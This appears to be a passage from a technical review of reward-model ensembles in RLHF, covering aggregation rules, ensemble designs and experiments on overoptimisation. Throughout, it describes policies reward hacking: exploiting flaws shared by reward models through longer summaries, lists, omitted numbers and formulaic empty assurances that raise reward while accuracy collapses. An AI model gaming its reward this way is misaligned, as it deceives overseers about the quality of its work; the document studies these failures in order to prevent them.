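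In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The probability that a designer with a given true reward writes a particular proxy is proportional to

exp(β · expected true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training),

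where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. Alice's training map had no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava explains her choice exactly as well as one that ignores it. Her choice does reveal something about dirt and grass, because both were on the map.

The robot draws a sample of possible rewards and plans for the worst of them. Suppose three sampled rewards all give −1 for a square of dirt, but give −10, 0 and 4 for a square of lava. A route over two squares of dirt and one of lava scores −12, −2 and 2, while a detour over six squares of dirt scores −6 under all three rewards. The robot takes the detour because its worst score is −6, compared with −12 for the lava route. It would cross the lava if it compared average scores instead, since the lava route averages −4 and the detour −6.

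In simulated worlds, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. The task was much harder when the robot first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, since it could then mistake lava for a target before any reward applied. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's caution also makes it avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

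### Five ways to combine the scores

The sampled rewards in the lava example are a kind of ensemble. In any ensemble, an *aggregation rule* turns the members' scores into one. Write r₁ to r_k for the members' scores on a response, m for their mean, v for their variance (the average of (rᵢ − m)²) and s for their standard deviation, √v. The common rules are:

- mean: m = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- median: the middle score
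- minimum: the lowest score
- mean minus standard deviation: m − s
- variance penalty: m − λv, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Coste and colleagues used the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, which worked best at λ = 0.5 in their best-of-n tests. In *Helping or Herding* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation.

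Suppose the five members of an ensemble score three responses. A is good and scores 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. B is worse but exploits a flaw in the fifth member, so it scores 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 4.4. C is bad but exploits flaws in all five members, so it scores 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.8.

| Rule | A (good) | B (fools one) | C (fools all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.80 |
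| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.70 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.94 | −0.40 | 1.74 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.80 |

The mean ranks B above A, but it is still safer than the fifth member alone because it puts B ahead by only 0.2 points instead of 3.4. If only one of seven members overrated B, B's mean would fall to 0.97 and A would rank higher. But with further training, the policy may find a response that the faulty member overrates by 10 points instead of 4, and taking the mean does not protect against that.

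The minimum protects against exploitation as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. But a single low score decides the result, even if that score is the mistake. A fourth response that scores 2.0 on four members and 0.5 on the fifth would lose to A under the minimum but beat it under every other rule in the table.

The two penalties treat small disagreements differently. Suppose four members agree and the fifth overrates a response by d. The mean rises by 0.2d and the standard deviation by 0.4d, so m − s always falls. The variance rises by 0.16d², so with λ = 0.5 the variance-penalised score changes by 0.2d − 0.08d², which is positive until d reaches 2.5. Under the variance penalty, a policy can therefore still gain reward from a small error in one member. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score quadruples the variance but only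 doubles the mean.

No rule catches C. Its scores lie as close together as A's, so the members' disagreement gives no sign that anything is wrong.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the choice between rules with a single derivation (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). It starts from a probability distribution over rewards and derives one effective reward. One of its two routes to that reward is to plan for the worst distribution near the estimated one, with a charge for KL divergence between the two. For equally likely scores, the standard solution to such a problem is

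−τ · log(average of exp(−rᵢ/τ)),

where τ is the size of the charge. A very large τ gives the mean, and a τ near zero gives the minimum. When the scores differ only a little, the formula is close to m − v/(2τ), so τ = 1 matches the variance penalty with λ = 0.5. Large errors have a different effect. At τ = 1, B scores 0.62, and raising the fifth member's score even further would add almost nothing.

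A penalty can also account for uncertainty about what people want. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), the agent loses reward when the members of an ensemble disagree, and also when three simulated annotators disagree.

### Why the scores need a shared zero point

Comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward model's scale, so each member's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by a different constant. The mean still ranks the responses in the same order, because every response's mean score shifts by the same amount. With the other rules for combining scores, these constants can change the ranking.

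Suppose the fifth member in the example subtracts 4 from every score. It ranks the three responses in the same order, but A's minimum is now −3.0 and B's is 0.4, so taking the minimum favours the exploit. If the fifth member adds 4 instead, A's scores become 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 5.0. Their variance is about 2.56, the same as B's in the original example, so a variance penalty would lower a good response's score as much as it lowered the exploit's.

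Eisenstein and colleagues remove this freedom during training by adding a term to the loss for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²,

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response, and η is a small positive number. Scores of 12 and 11 predict the same choice as scores of 0.5 and −0.5, but the first pair adds 529η to the loss and the second adds nothing. Every member therefore learns to put its zero near the midpoint of the responses that people compared. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", already have a fixed zero and need no such term.

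Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found the same problem with rewards written by a designer. If every sampled reward gives one action a score of zero, a worst-case planner chooses another action only when all the sampled rewards prefer it. The designer's choice of zero point therefore determines which action the robot falls back on when the rewards disagree. Of the zero points they tried, the average behaviour in the training environment worked best.

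A newer design takes the minimum over rewards implied by policies instead of rewards from reward models. A policy trained directly on comparisons implies a reward for each response, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several such policies. It centres each policy's rewards by subtracting their average over responses to the same prompt that were outside that policy's training sample, then takes the lowest centred reward.

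### Where the differences between members come from

Five identical reward models would give no more protection than one. The least compute-intensive way to make them differ is to change the random seed for fine-tuning, the stage in which a pretrained language model learns to predict human choices. In the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, the seed set the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the training data. Everything else was the same. All members trained on the same comparisons because a member trained on fewer would have been less accurate.

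Other researchers accept that loss in exchange for more variety. The ensemble in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) has three reward models, each trained on a random sample drawn with replacement from the same data. If such a sample is as large as the original dataset, it contains on average about 63% of the distinct comparisons.

Eisenstein and colleagues made their ensemble members differ earlier, starting in pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses,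 they picked different ones more than half the time. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how differently two reward models will steer a policy.

Pretraining five language models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one five times. Members could also come from model families with different architectures and pretraining data. Either way, an ordinary ensemble has to store and run every member. Several research groups have looked for ways to keep the variety among members with less compute and memory.

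### Members that share one network

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues attached three reward heads to one network and used the lowest of the three scores. The heads share the rest of the network, so each extra head adds a few thousand parameters instead of 1.3 billion. They trained policies for 15 passes through the data to provoke overoptimisation. With a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three heads did better than the single model and reached about the same gold reward as three separate models. They also needed only one pass of reward-model training, while the separate models needed three.

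The heads can differ only in how they weigh the information in h. If a good response and a flawed one produce nearly the same h, every head will give them nearly the same score.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets members differ inside the network as well. Each adapter leaves a large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, W contains about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 66,000. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble of five adapters on one language model. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this meant training 1.25% of the parameters.

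Adapters trained in this way tend to be too similar, so Zhai and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pushes them apart. The term stacks the A matrices of all five adapters into one tall matrix and favours a high ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For example, if two adapters have one row each and both rows are (1, 0), the ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the ratio rises to 1.41 because they point in different directions.

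On comparisons of helpful dialogue, the Llama ensemble reached 72.0% accuracy with this term and 71.0% without it, against 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model. On summaries, with a much smaller model, the term made no difference to accuracy, but it made the ensemble's disagreement grow steadily throughout policy training. Without the term, disagreement rose sharply until the KL divergence reached about 50, which made good responses hard to tell from overoptimised ones.

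Zhai and colleagues then trained policies on the mean score minus a multiple of the standard deviation. On summaries, training on the mean alone still led to clear overoptimisation, which the penalty removed. The ensemble also beat a single reward model on dialogue, but this is weaker evidence because the gold reward model for that task had 3 billion parameters, fewer than the model it was evaluating. The researchers add that calculating the nuclear norm slows training and that the penalty may discourage good but unusual responses.

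### Members merged into one model

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the ensemble members' weights instead of their scores. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates. The runs can also start from different checkpoints of the model's earlier instruction training. Averaging each weight across the runs gives a single reward model, which takes no more compute to run than one member.

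Averaging the weights of fine-tuned reward models works because their shared pretraining keeps the weights close enough that the averaged model is at least as accurate as the individual models are on average. Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks would normally produce a useless one, so the method can't combine different model families.

Ramé and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging in a simplified model where a fraction p of the runs learn to use some feature of a response. Averaging the runs' scores gives the feature an influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p², because the average shrinks both the part of the network that detects the feature and the part that turns it into reward. With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn keeps an influence of 0.81, while one that 20% learn drops to 0.04. Weight averaging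 therefore suppresses the quirks of individual runs more than an ordinary ensemble does. When the researchers swapped a quarter of the training labels, the weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaged scores did, and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

They also trained policies to write summaries, and a policy trained on six averaged models beat one trained on the best single model 79.4% of the time. The judge was the language model that had labelled the training data, so the figure measures agreement with that model more than with people. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the peak. A weight average of two models also did better than an ordinary ensemble of two, but the researchers did not test larger ensembles because of the computing power required.

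The merged model gives only one score, so training can't use the minimum of several scores or penalise disagreement between them. The merged model also keeps any fault that all the runs learn, since p² is 1 when p is 1. Ramé and colleagues give the example of reward models that all rely on the length of a summary.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create variety within a single training run. They copy some of a language model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, into eight "experts". One expert handles every token and has a fixed weight of 0.75. A small network called a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token, and these share the remaining 0.25. After training the model on comparisons, they merge the eight experts into one layer by taking a weighted average. The first expert keeps its weight of 0.75, and the others' weights come from another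 200 steps of training on 1,000 comparisons.

With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, this took about two hours of training, against one hour for a single reward model and four for an ensemble of four. The merged model ran as fast as a single one, while the ensemble took 4.04 times as long. Fu and Xue trained policies on each and had GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, compare the responses. The version with six active experts came out ahead of all three ensemble rules:

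| Ensemble rule | Merged model wins | Ties | Merged model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

With four active experts, however, the merged model did worse than the mean, winning 11.8% of comparisons and losing 17.1%. The gold reward still declined after its peak, though much less than with a single reward model. All of these reward models were weak. The best merged version predicted human choices 58% to 61% of the time, depending on the dataset, and the single model was right 44.6% of the time on helpfulness, which is worse than guessing. The advantage may not carry over to reward models that start out more accurate.

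*PIRA* (Fu and Xue, 2025) uses a single reward model in place of separate ensemble members. The model scores each response under several versions of the evaluation instructions, with some randomness in its final layers, and the method averages the scores. Averaging reduces chance variation, but it does not remove a bias that the model has under every version of the instructions.

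## How much have ensembles reduced overoptimisation in experiments?

In most experiments, a policy trained on an ensemble ended up better than one trained on a single reward model. The gain varied widely, though, and several tests from 2025 and 2026 showed little or no benefit.

### A test with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model in place of people. This model had 7 billion parameters and chose the better of two responses to each of about 46,000 instructions. They then trained proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters on those choices. Each ensemble had five proxy models of the same size, which differed only in their random seed. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

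People who label responses often disagree with each other a quarter of the time or more. To imitate this, the researchers also ran the experiment with 25% of the labels reversed.

The best-of-n tests used values of n up to 12,500, or a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so it is hard to infer from them how much better people would find the responses.

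Whether the gold score fell as n grew is more informative. Coste and colleagues found that it did not fall under *conservative optimisation*, which combines the members' scores by a rule that gives a lower result when they disagree. They tested two such rules, the minimum and the variance penalty. The plain mean also avoided overoptimisation with clean labels, but not with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, conservative optimisation reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it and barely reduced the gold reward. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced the gold reward that the policy reached.

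The conservative rules seem to have worked better than the mean because the policy trained on the mean kept moving towards responses that only some ensemble members overrated. With noisy labels, the variance among members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty.

The benefit persisted with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, which were almost as large as the policy, and with different amounts of training data. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member usually added little.

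### A test with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human labels. In one task the policy summarised Reddit posts, and in another it continued a conversation as a helpful assistant. In a third, it summarised news articles and was rewarded when a model classified the summary as supported by the article.

The researchers used 25 reward models for each task and size to compare five-member ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. A larger T5 model, trained on the same human preferences, scored the responses. The table gives win rates, the share of prompts on which this model scored the selected response above one from the reference policy. These results are for reward models with 3 billion parameters and ensembles that used the mean of their members' scores.

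| Task | Single reward model | Ensemble, different fine-tuning | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On summaries, different pretraining raised the gain over a single model from 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points. The aggregation rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was usually worse. Conservative rules did slightly better on summaries with the smallest reward models (220 million parameters), where subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave a win rate of 73.1%, against 72.1% for the mean alone.

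Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from the reference policy and led to clear overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of several KL penalty strengths. The next table shows the larger judge's average scores for dialogue with 220-million-parameter reward models, again using the mean.

| KL penalty coefficient | Single reward model | Ensemble, different fine-tuning | Ensemble, different pretraining |
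|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At a penalty coefficient of 0.1, using an ensemble instead of a single reward model made little difference. As the penalty weakened, the policy trained on a single model was the first to get worse. The ensemble whose members had different pretraining maintained its score the longest, but that score also fell at the weakest penalty. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the scores for both ensembles were still rising at a coefficient of 0.01, while the single model's score had begun to fall slightly.

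The larger T5 model was trained on the same preferences as the reward models, so it might share their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, to compare responses. Its comparisons also favoured the ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the T5 evaluation had.

### The exploits that survived

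Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific habits that the policies had picked up during reinforcement learning, using ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

- In dialogue, about half of the responses became lists. In the human preference data, only about 8% of responses were lists, and they were no more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. The longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
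- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer specific claims gives the reward model less to mark as unsupported.

Policies trained on individual members developed the same habits, although only three of the five produced as many lists as the policy trained on the ensemble. Because the members all rewarded these habits, combining their scores could not prevent them. On the news task, ensembles helped only slightly, and different pretraining made little difference. The researchers suggest that all the reward models there rewarded the same simple strategy of writing less.

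Models exploited the reward by writing longer summaries of Reddit posts and shorter summaries of news articles. A fixed penalty on long responses would therefore have discouraged the exploit on Reddit posts but encouraged the one on news articles.

### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative optimisation practically eliminates overoptimisation in best-of-n, and in reinforcement learning if a small KL penalty is added. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Both groups found that ensembles outperform single reward models, and differences in their methods can explain much of their disagreement about how much overoptimisation remained.

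In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results. If it overrated long responses, the proxies could learn to do the same, and longer responses would count as an improvement. The experiment could therefore measure how far the proxies departed from the gold model, but not the errors they had learned from it.

Human labels can be biased. In the Reddit data, people's preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and reinforcement learning greatly exaggerated that difference. Reversing a quarter of the labels at random doesn't reproduce such a bias, because random reversals don't favour any particular feature. Biased labels cannot explain every exploit, however, since the reward models also favoured lists with no evident cause in the preference data.

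The groups also trained their policies differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score over a single run of 3,000 steps in most of their reinforcement-learning tests. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each penalty strength, until the policy had roughly stopped changing. They point out that a policy partway through a run may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses at its current KL divergence. It may also not have found ways to exploit the reward model.

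In best-of-n, by contrast, Coste and colleagues optimised much harder than Eisenstein and colleagues. Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses, which corresponds to 8.4 nats of KL divergence, while Eisenstein and colleagues sampled up to 64, which corresponds to about 3.2. The smaller experiment therefore doesn't contradict Coste and colleagues' finding that conservative rules prevented overoptimisation at very large n.

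Coste and colleagues relied mainly on average gold scores, which can rise even as a policy starts formatting half of its responses as lists. Eisenstein and colleagues found this change because they checked for it directly.

The groups may have disagreed about the mean because their reward models differed in size. Small models trained on noisy labels make more chance errors, and these differ between members, so a penalty for disagreement has more errors to correct. With larger, more accurate members, the penalty has fewer errors to correct but still lowers the scores of good responses on which the members happen to disagree.

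### Ensembles built from successive rounds of feedback

Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training and left open whether ensembles would help when new feedback arrives during training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of feedback with the same 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model and used it to train the policy again.

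One version combined the reward models from all rounds so far. With 70-million-parameter reward models, taking their mean was not significantly better than using only the newest one. Training a single reward model on the comparisons from every round worked better. With 160-million-parameter reward models, taking the mean or the minimum worked considerably better than it had with the smaller models, and by the fourth round both methods came close to matching the single model trained on all the comparisons. A little overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method.

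This answers only part of the question, because the older members had never seen responses from the later policies and may have scored them inaccurately. Wolf and colleagues did not test several reward models all trained on the pooled comparisons, which would be closer to the original ensembles.

### Larger models and negative results

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested ensembles at a larger scale, with 8-billion-parameter policies and reward models and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They compared two ensemble rules, the mean and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, with adversarial training, in which a policy learned to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. They added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as rejected responses, trained a new reward model and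 repeated the process.

Policies trained on the resulting single reward model did at least as well as those trained on the ensembles, as judged by the gold model. With real human preferences, this method gave the most stable training of those tested. Policies improved for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The method took about three times as much computation as ordinary training, mostly to search for the adversarial responses.

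The same experiments give a reason to doubt penalties on disagreement. On ordinary responses, like those a policy writes at the start of training, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score (−0.05), so a penalty would mostly add noise. The correlation was much stronger (−0.70) on the unusual, adversarial responses that the search had found.

An ensemble can also do worse than a single reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two while testing its own method. The ensemble had three members and a penalty based on the standard deviation. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

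| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Single reward model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

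On summaries, the ensemble did worse than the single reward model with all four policies. It left the smallest policy worse than it had been before training. That policy should have been a good case for an ensemble, because training on a single reward model raised its win rate to about 56% before overoptimisation brought it down to 21%. A judge from a different model family also ranked the ensemble below the single reward model.

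On general instructions, training with a single reward model made the policies worse than they were before. Training with the ensemble largely prevented this decline but produced no clear improvement.

The comparison was not entirely even, because Ono and colleagues gave the ensemble smaller members to keep the total number of parameters similar, such as three 410-million-parameter models against one with a billion. But using three members with a billion parameters each did not help the smallest policy, which had a win rate of 5.9%. Four of the six ensemble results in the table come from a single training run, and three members may be too few, given how much Coste and colleagues gained from a fourth. These results show that an ensemble can fail badly, but they don't establish how common such failures are.

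### Combining different kinds of evaluator

Reward models that differ only in their random seeds may be too similar, so some researchers have combined models with different designs or purposes. Hong and colleagues added the object detector to the human preference score in their image experiments. This made training more stable, but the preference score still dominated, and the images remained unrealistically colourful.

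*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also describes exploits that appeared in work on combining rewards. The researchers examined 205 failures of a trained image model and found that it repeatedly added unrequested, garbled text and produced photorealistic images when the prompt asked for another style. They added another reward to discourage both. They also warn that rewarding faithfulness to the prompt alongside human preference may encourage a model to insert extra objects that make the requested ones easier to recognise, which can clutter the image.

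A mathematics experiment is a stricter test because the true reward is whether the answer is correct. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. An evaluator model received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigned to "yes".

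At first, training with the model as its own evaluator worked almost as well as training on the true answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. But when training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or they repeated the final answer many times.

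Rentschler and Roberts then used four evaluators: the model being trained and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities, so a very low probability from one evaluator lowers the reward more than it would if the probabilities were averaged. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.31. Averaging the probabilities would give about 0.75.

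The four evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward rose. The model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. The evaluators came from different developers, so they probably differed more from each other than models pretrained with different seeds do. Adding more evaluators might not have helped. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that larger ensembles approach the best achievable gold reward if their members are unbiased, but not if they share wrong preferences.

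A few known answers helped more than the extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy remained stable throughout the longer training. When they included it in only 1%, accuracy declined slightly.

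## Why do ensemble members share errors, and can their disagreement reveal this?

Rentschler and Roberts's four evaluators came from different developers but still shared errors, and averaging does not remove an error that every member makes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much protection an ensemble still gives when its members share part of their error.

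### Shared and individual error

Write each member's score for a response as

score = true quality + c + u,

where c is the shared error, which is the same for every member, and u is the member's individual error. Both vary from one response to the next and average zero. Suppose each member's total error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Then c has variance ρσ² and u has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Taking the mean of J members leaves c unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by J. The variance of the mean's error is therefore

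ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore worth only as much as

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members, which is its effective number of members. Five members with ρ = 0.5 are worth 1.67. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of members can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The members' disagreement on a response is the variance of their scores. True quality and c are the same for every member, so only the individual errors contribute to this variance. The table compares three ensembles of five members, all with σ = 1.

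| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Effective members | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.08 |

The ensemble whose members disagree most has the most accurate mean, and the one whose members nearly always agree has the least accurate. Low disagreement is therefore no evidence that an ensemble is reliable. Within a single ensemble, unusually high disagreement on a response can still indicate large individual errors, and conservative aggregation rules rely on this.

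### What a search can exploit

Best-of-n looks for high scores, so it favours responses whose errors raise the score. Let K be the number of responses drawn and v the variance of the mean's error. Afrin and Shihab proved that, on average, the ensemble overstates the quality of the response it selects by at most

√(2v log K),

using the natural logarithm. This leaves out any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, because such an error can't affect which one wins.

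With σ = 1 and K = 32, the limit is 2.63 for one reward model and 2.04 for five with ρ = 0.5. Infinitely many members would lower it only to 1.86. Drawing more responses can cancel the benefit of the extra members. With 1,024 responses instead of 32, the five-member limit rises to 2.88, which is higher than the limit for one reward model with 32 responses.

The proof starts from the fact that the selected response's error cannot exceed the largest error among the K responses. For any positive number t, that largest error is at most 1/t times the logarithm of the sum of exp(t × error) over all K. If large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v, each exponential has an expected value of at most exp(t²v/2). The expected largest error is then at most

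(log K)/t + tv/2.

This is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), which gives the formula.

The condition on large errors matters because a reward model's errors can have a small variance even if a few are enormous, and a search may find those few. The errors must also average zero over the responses that the search draws from. The responses don't have to be independent, and the search can use earlier scores to choose what to try next, provided the errors still meet both conditions given all earlier responses and scores. Training a policy can break these conditions by moving it towards responses that the reward models misjudge, so the limit is better suited to best-of-n with a fixed language model than to reinforcement learning.

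The limit is also loose. In simulations with normally distributed errors and 120 combinations of J, ρ and K, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* has a theorem about policies trained with a KL penalty to maximise the mean reward of an ensemble whose members come from independent training runs. As the number of members n grows, the policy's expected true reward approaches that of the best policy for r̄, the average reward over all possible runs. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the members halves it. But the best policy for r̄ is the right one only if r̄ equals the true reward, and it does not when all the runs learn the same bias from the same comparisons.

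A designer cannot use the theorem to work out how many members are enough, because its guaranteed gap includes a factor that can be very large. When all rewards lie between −1 and 1, this factor can reach exp(2/β)/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. For β = 0.1, that is about five billion.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose all five members score a response at 1.8. Its true quality could be 1.8, or it could be 0, with every member overrating it by 1.8. The scores are the same in both cases.

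Afrin and Shihab state that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, whatever its pattern. If every member's error on a response rises by some amount and the response's true quality falls by the same amount, the scores don't change. Neither does anything calculated from them, including the members' disagreement and the correlations between their scores. Detecting a shared error therefore takes outside evidence or further assumptions, which is why no aggregation rule could catch the response that all five members scored wrongly in the earlier example.

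Human judgements and known answers can provide outside evidence of shared errors. Another reward model is a less reliable reference. If researchers estimate each member's error by subtracting the reference model's score from the member's score, any random error in the reference appears in every estimate, exactly as a shared error would. In one simulation, the error of the ensemble mean had a true variance of 0.625, but a noisy reference led to an estimate of 1.63. If the reference instead has the same error as the members, the subtraction hides it, as can happen in experiments with a gold reward model.

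Researchers could remove random noise by using two references with independent errors, estimating the members' errors with each, and measuring how the two sets of estimates vary together. In the simulation, this gave an estimate of 0.62. But it is hard to know whether two real reward models have independent errors, or even whether they measure the same thing. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that their rankings of responses had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

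Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without any labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked pairs of language models to judge opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. The check missed the rest, mostly because at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. When both models do this, their answers are as consistent as they would be if both were right.

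Gorbett and colleagues also looked for signs of shared error in the models' internal activations. They trained a classifier on claims that both models had accepted, some true and some false. Given one true and one false claim, it ranked the false one as more suspect 82% of the time on the kinds of data it was trained on, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets. A classifier that used one model's activations did as well as one that used both, so comparing the two models added nothing.

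*CARE* (Confounder-Aware Aggregation for Reliable LLM Evaluation) instead assumes that the scores mix true quality with hidden influences that affect several judges, such as a shared preference for long answers, and tries to separate them statistically. The result depends on whether the assumed structure is right, which the scores alone cannot establish.

### An audit with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on 320 school mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. A small language model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Five reward models scored the solutions: three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. The researchers tested every combination of reward models, from one to all five, and reserved 120 problems for the final comparison.

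The five reward models together selected correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average. The 95% confidence interval is 0.3 to 5.8 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. The evidence that the ensemble also reduced overstatement was clearer.

No aggregation rule selected significantly better solutions than the plain mean. With all five reward models and 32 solutions per problem, the mean picked a correct solution to 12 of the 120 problems. Taking the minimum, penalising disagreement, and weighting the models based on the correlations between their errors each got 13. The CARE method got 11, and the single reward model that had done best on the other problems got 9.

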